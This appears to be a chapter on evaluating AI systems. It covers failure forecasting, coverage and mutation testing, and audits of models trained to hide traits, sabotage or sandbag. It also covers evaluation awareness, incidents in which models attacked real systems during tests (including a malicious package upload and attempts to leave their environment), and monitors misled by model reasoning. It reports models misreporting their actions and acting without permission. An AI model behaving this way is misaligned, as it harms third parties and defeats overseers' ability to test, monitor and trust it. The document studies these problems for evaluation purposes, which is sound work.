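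The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the sample. An attacker who learns from each reply breaks this assumption, as does a new group of users. The fit also depends on only ten values, so another sample can give a noticeably different forecast. If a failure occurs only with a kind of prompt that is missing from the sample, those ten values won't reflect it. The researchers tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the number of prompts they had sampled, whereas large services receive billions of prompts.

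Later work has extended the idea. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts (309 requests with 25 paraphrases each) and reliably predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a prompt above a given level of risk. Anyone repeating this should keep all the paraphrases of a request on the same side of the split, or the held-out prompts will be too similar to those used to make the prediction. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training the model itself so that its results on a small sample of tasks accurately predict its worst result on a larger one.

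### Can testers measure coverage inside the network?

Testers of ordinary software can at least count the lines of code that their tests have run. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed an alternative measure for testing neural networks, called neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Unlike a neural network's code coverage, its neuron coverage differs between test sets. It also differs between networks. A standard set of 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits activated 57.7% of the neurons in one network and 83.6% in another.

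Other researchers then proposed stricter versions. One divides the range of each neuron's outputs during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts how many neurons the tests push beyond that range.

It was hard to show that higher coverage finds more faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title, where robustness means that a network keeps giving the right answer when somebody alters the input slightly. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many test sets with the number of faults they revealed and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection.

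*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed an earlier result that searching for inputs that raise neuron coverage is less effective than using gradients. Gradients show how to change an input to push the network towards a mistake. But retraining on the mistakes found with gradients did not repair those found through coverage. The two searches therefore seem to find different faults, which is a reason to keep coverage as a supplement.

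Most of this research used networks that classify pictures. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models, from BERT (2018) to a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters (2023). They made small changes to sentences and compared the altered sentences that caused a wrong answer with those that did not. If coverage tracked faults, the first group should have raised it much more. The difference was only 0.32%, so coverage rose mainly because the sentences were new.

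Coverage was better at measuring variety. It was higher for test sets with more spread-out inputs in 26 of 33 combinations of model, task and measure, and higher for sets with a more even mix of categories in 30. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests produced only slightly more inputs that caused errors (4.56% more according to the paper's abstract, 3.35% according to its introduction). A tester who wants variety can probably get it with less computation by comparing the prompts themselves than by recording every neuron in a large model.

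Testers can also measure how much real use the test grid covers by taking a random sample of, say, 1,000 real conversations and trying to place each one in a cell. If 120 fit nowhere, the grid misses about 12% of use, and reading those 120 will suggest new cells. This method doesn't show whether the tests in a filled cell are good.

### Planting faults in software

Mutation testing checks how well tests detect faults in ordinary programs. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and runs the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. If a test fails, it has detected the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

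Suppose the function `max(a, b)` returns a if a > b and otherwise returns b. The three tests (1, 2), (10, −9) and (9, 9) run every line and cover every group in the specification. If a tool changes the condition to a > b + 1, all three tests still pass, but `max(5, 4)` now returns 4. To catch this surviving mutant, the tests need a pair in which a is larger by exactly one. If the tool instead changes the condition to a ≥ b, no test can detect the change, because the function returns the same number either way. Testers have to recognise such harmless mutants and leave them out of the score.

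Mutants are useful only if tests that catch them also catch real mistakes. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) looked for this link in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. They found it for 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation, and the remaining 17% had no link to mutants. The number of mutants a test set detected was a better guide to how well it found real faults than the share of statements it ran. Seeing the mutants their tests miss also seems to help developers, who write stronger tests in response, according to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021).

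Testers can also mutate a generative system's instructions. Suppose a tester adds a line telling an online shop's assistant to refund £5 too much on orders placed on a Sunday. If the tests still pass, either they contain no Sunday orders or the oracle missed the wrong amounts. The tester can find out which by giving the oracle replies with known mistakes. Bloom's developers checked their tool with secret instructions of this kind.

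### Models trained to have a hidden trait

Some faults come from training rather than instructions, so researchers also deliberately train faulty models and ask auditors to find the fault. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known mistakes in a reward model, which scores answers during training, and not to reveal this aim. Four teams then investigated the language model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the fault. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. Outside testers of a commercial model would usually lack this access too.

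Comparing auditing methods requires more than one faulty model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, each with one of 14 hidden traits, such as flattering users or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers made four models for each trait by combining two ways of training in the trait with two ways of training the model not to disclose it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the trait at the end of each investigation. The success rule was generous, since only one of the ten guesses had to be right.

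Using only ordinary conversation, the agent found the trait in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the faulty model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools lowered the success rate. It fell to 30.9% when the agent could read summaries of conversations from Petri, partly because the agent pursued suspicions from the summaries instead of exploring for itself.

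The way the researchers planted the traits also made a large difference. The easiest models to audit had learned their trait from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 51.3% across all tools. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Their average was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. A study that used only the easiest models would have made several tools look much more useful than they were on the hardest ones.

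Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that planting a trait can also damage the rest of the model. Two models showed a planted trait equally often, but one kept repeating itself when answering ordinary questions. The researchers then retrained 80 published models by a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the better an agent could work out its hidden rule using a tool that reads likely words from the model's internal activations. A damaged model can therefore make a useful tool look worse than it is.

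A test of auditors also needs models without a planted fault, since otherwise an auditor could succeed by suspecting every model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work without trying to hide it. With help from an automated agent, the auditor correctly judged which were saboteurs within two hours. The agent's report and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three. The averages hid clear evidence against the other two, which the auditor found by reading the worst-scoring of the agent's roughly 2,100 conversations.

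Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, using models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Their auditors classified only one of five models correctly, or two of five when they could also train the models.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Testers can plant faults in a system to estimate how many natural ones remain, but the estimate depends almost entirely on an assumption they can't check, which is how easy natural faults are to find compared with planted ones. Suppose testers plant 20 faults, and their tests find 16 of them as well as 8 natural faults. If the tests are equally likely to find natural faults, those 8 are 80% of the total, so there were about 10 and 2 remain. If the tests are only half as likely to find natural faults, the 8 are 40% of the total, so there were about 20 and 12 remain.

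Planted faults may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones, so results on them could overstate or understate how well a test finds real faults. In ordinary software, Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues think their hidden traits may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training leaves clear traces in a network, while a trait that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues note that models directly trained to have a fault may be harder to detect than models whose fault arose by accident. Planted faults also cover only the kinds of fault that someone thought of.

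The samples are usually small as well. Finding three saboteurs out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, since a test with that rate would still find all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

False alarms matter more in a real audit, where most models may not have the fault being tested for. Suppose 1 model in 20 has the fault, and an audit catches 90% of the faulty models but also flags 20% of the healthy ones. Only about 19% of the models it flags will have the fault. An experiment in which every model is faulty can't measure this problem, because it includes no healthy models that could be flagged by mistake.

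A planted fault that the tests miss is easier to interpret. If the shop's tests pass while the assistant overpays on Sundays, they would also miss any natural fault with the same effect. The tester can add Sunday orders to the tests or fix the oracle, then plant the fault again to check that the tests now catch it.

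## Do test results hold once the model is in use?

A test set that catches every planted fault can still give a misleading failure rate, because people don't use a system the way testers do. Testers tend to write clear, complete requests and keep conversations short, while users make typing errors, leave out details and return to the same conversation for days. The product may have tools and standing instructions that the tested version lacked. Its users may ask about other subjects or write in other languages, and its developers may change it after testing. A tester can measure the effect of each difference by varying it alone:

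| Difference | Comparison that measures its effect |
|---|---|
| Cleaner prompts | The same requests in the tester's words and in real users' words |
| Shorter conversations | The same request at the start of a conversation and after 5, 20 and 50 turns |
| Other tools and instructions | The same conversations in the test environment and in the full product |
| Different users | The average failure rate with each language and subject weighted by its share of the tests, then by its share of real use |
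| Later changes | The same test cases before release, every week afterwards and after every update |

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured two of these differences at OpenAI. They took ChatGPT conversations from the months when people were using GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. The failure rate in these replies could differ from the rate after GPT-5.4's release because users might have started asking for different things or because the test environment might not match the product. To separate the two causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in the test environment on conversations from after its release. Any remaining gap between the failure rates in the test and in the product had to come mainly from the environment.

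The test environment caused the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the software producing the test replies worked differently from the live product, and they have since corrected it. The conversations all came from ChatGPT users, so the result doesn't show that prompts written by testers would have forecast as accurately.

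Failure rates also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of failure varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this variation. A score from before release can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

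Tests also differ from use in that a model may be able to tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The usual way to measure this is to show a model transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether somebody needed the answer or only wanted to score it. Each transcript's score was the share of replies that pointed to a test.

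The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts, but they used different transcripts, so the figures are not directly comparable.

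Measurements of how well a model can tell tests from real use are easy to distort. Li and colleagues found that using questions chosen for one model could underestimate another's ability by up to 0.08. Ratings also depended on which model had written the replies in a real transcript. In one experiment, all six models rated coding sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. If most of a study's real transcripts came from Claude and its test transcripts came from other models, a model could score well by recognising Claude's style.

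A model that can say whether it is being tested when asked may not think about it unprompted. Researchers therefore also search models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of runs in 2025. Anthropic reported that the share rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These counts give a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it in its reasoning.

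A model can identify tests far more often when asked than it mentions being tested in its reasoning. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious features, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive most of these judgements. During the tests, the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation in 27% of runs designed to elicit scheming, and never in four tests of ability.

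Neither measure shows whether awareness changes behaviour. Testers can check this with matched pairs of scenarios that differ only in the signs of a test. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can instead weaken those associated with awareness. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such changes altered behaviour relevant to safety. OpenAI also states that awareness has influenced the results of alignment tests.

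When a model can recognise tests, its measured failure rate may be lower or higher than the rate in use. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 5% of the time otherwise, testers will measure a failure rate of about 1%, while users will experience 4.8%. But a model may also misbehave more when it thinks it is being tested, because its actions seem to have no consequences. With the two rates swapped, testers will measure about 5% and users will experience 1.2%. Tests of ability can also mislead in either direction, because a model may deliberately do badly or work out which benchmark it is taking and cheat.

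### When a test's premise is false

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the internet connected.

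Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped the attack when it realised its mistake, but continued in most reruns from the same point. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because the company's name was almost the same as the fictional target's.

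Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the incidents. At the time, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. The September assessment withdraws that explanation because the explanation relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident without the preceding context, the model was much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning during the incident had been biased towards continuing the task.

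Anthropic also edited the transcripts and reran the models from important moments. For Opus 4.7, it compared four versions:

| Addition to the transcript | Runs in which the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

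Evidence that the model lacked permission made a difference, but more evidence that the company was real did not, probably because the model already accepted that it was. For Mythos 5, by contrast, stronger signs that the situation was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

If testers tell a model "you have no internet access", they can check that claim with an ordinary unit test that tries to reach an outside address before each run. They should also name the systems the model may attack, which none of these instructions did, and give the model a working way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task, but the command failed. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

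If the instructions say that nothing is real, a harmful action may be a reasonable move in an exercise, so the test gives little evidence about what the model would do elsewhere. A tester could run three versions of the same situation. The first states the premise that nothing is real, and the evidence available to the model supports it. The second states the premise, but the evidence contradicts it. The third leaves the premise out. In the second version, the tester would check whether the model stops or asks before doing anything that would be harmful if the surroundings were real.

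A false premise can't explain every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model took unauthorised actions there too.

### Forecasts from real conversations

Testers can avoid many of the signs that a conversation is a test by starting from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of their rebuilt conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. They also used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would produce 20 kinds of failure, such as lying about its use of tools. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the rates in real use, which they measured with the same judge model and instructions.

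The method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes in which a failure's rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail, was right for 7. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are always much more common than others, and a forecast can score well just by getting that order right.

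A harder standard to beat is the assumption that each failure rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues' forecasts beat this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but not on average. They did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption in 8 of 11 cases, although a tester can't know in advance which rates will change. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

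The method has other limits. It produces only the next reply, so it leaves out how the user would have reacted, although simulating several turns gave no better forecasts in early experiments. Old conversations can't contain requests that people will make only after a model gains a new ability. The sample also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, and like any sample, it can miss very rare failures.

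Agents are harder to test this way because they act on files and services that have changed since the original session, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model then tried to tell the imitated sessions from the real ones. At first it mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. A better judge or the model under test might still notice a difference.

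Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes using public ones instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a given failure 64% of the time.

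The approach should also work for image generators. A developer could feed a random sample of recent prompts to the new generator, with the product's prompt rewriter and filters switched on. But users often ask for changes after seeing the first picture, and their old requests wouldn't fit the new generator's picture.

### Staged release and monitoring

A developer can also release a system to a few users first and expand access if the failure rate stays low. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit the release of GPT-6 Astra because it can find and exploit unknown security flaws. A company's own staff can use a system even earlier, and OpenAI requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff use them.

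The first users may be more expert or more careful than later ones, so the failure rate among them may not hold for everyone. Rare failures also take longer to appear in a small release. If the new model gets 1% of conversations, they will take about 100 times as long to appear as in a full release.

Monitoring continues the search for failures after release, but a monitor also needs an oracle, and the system's own words can mislead it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcripts of the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share rose to about 50%. For the unreleased research model, the reasoning revealed the attack, and the monitor flagged nothing without it. Developers may therefore need to run such a monitor twice, once with the model's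 reasoning and once without.

Developers can turn failures found through monitoring or investigation into tests. Anthropic had not foreseen misbehaviour this severe from its audits before release, partly because they had never combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since added three kinds of scenario to its standard tests: a badly configured capture-the-flag exercise, tasks that tempt a model to leave its isolated environment, and a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face.

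| Model | Severe harm in the exercise | Tried to leave its environment | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its environment but still caused severe simulated harm in a third of the exercises, so passing one scenario is weak evidence that a model will pass another. The percentages also can't be used to predict how often harm would occur in real use, because the auditing model that ran the exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise outside testing. The two newer models caused severe simulated harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. A more convincing simulation would make the results more informative, but the most direct test, repeating the exercise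 on real systems, would be unsafe.

### Deciding not to release a model

Test results sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

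OpenAI's new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

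A comparison with the previous model is easier to interpret than a failure rate alone, because many of a test's flaws affect both models. Suppose an old model misreports its actions in 20 of 2,000 test tasks and a new one does so in 50. The increase is 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the new model is probably worse on tasks like these. Developers must still decide whether 2.5% is too high, which depends on what users would do with the false reports. The comparison can mislead if the new model is better at recognising tests, as newer models often are.

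Developers can check their forecasts only for models they release, so withholding a model limits what they can learn about their tests. Nobody will find out how often GPT-6.1 Astra, which was withheld, would have misled the public. If companies withhold the models with the worst results, the forecasts they can check will mostly be for models that looked safe.

### What outside evaluators say

Outside organisations have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model alone can't reveal flaws in those procedures. Apollo Research therefore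 wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, though it has an interest in this because it is becoming such an evaluator.

Companies have begun to give outside assessors more access. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the cybersecurity incidents for at least eight weeks, using a wide range of transcripts and speaking to employees who may share confidential information. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

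Even with access, evaluators still have to work out what to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and sees no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that readers can't easily tell whether training has only taught models to do well on those benchmarks. An evaluator with access to the training tasks could check how closely they resemble the tests, then write new cases that differ from both.
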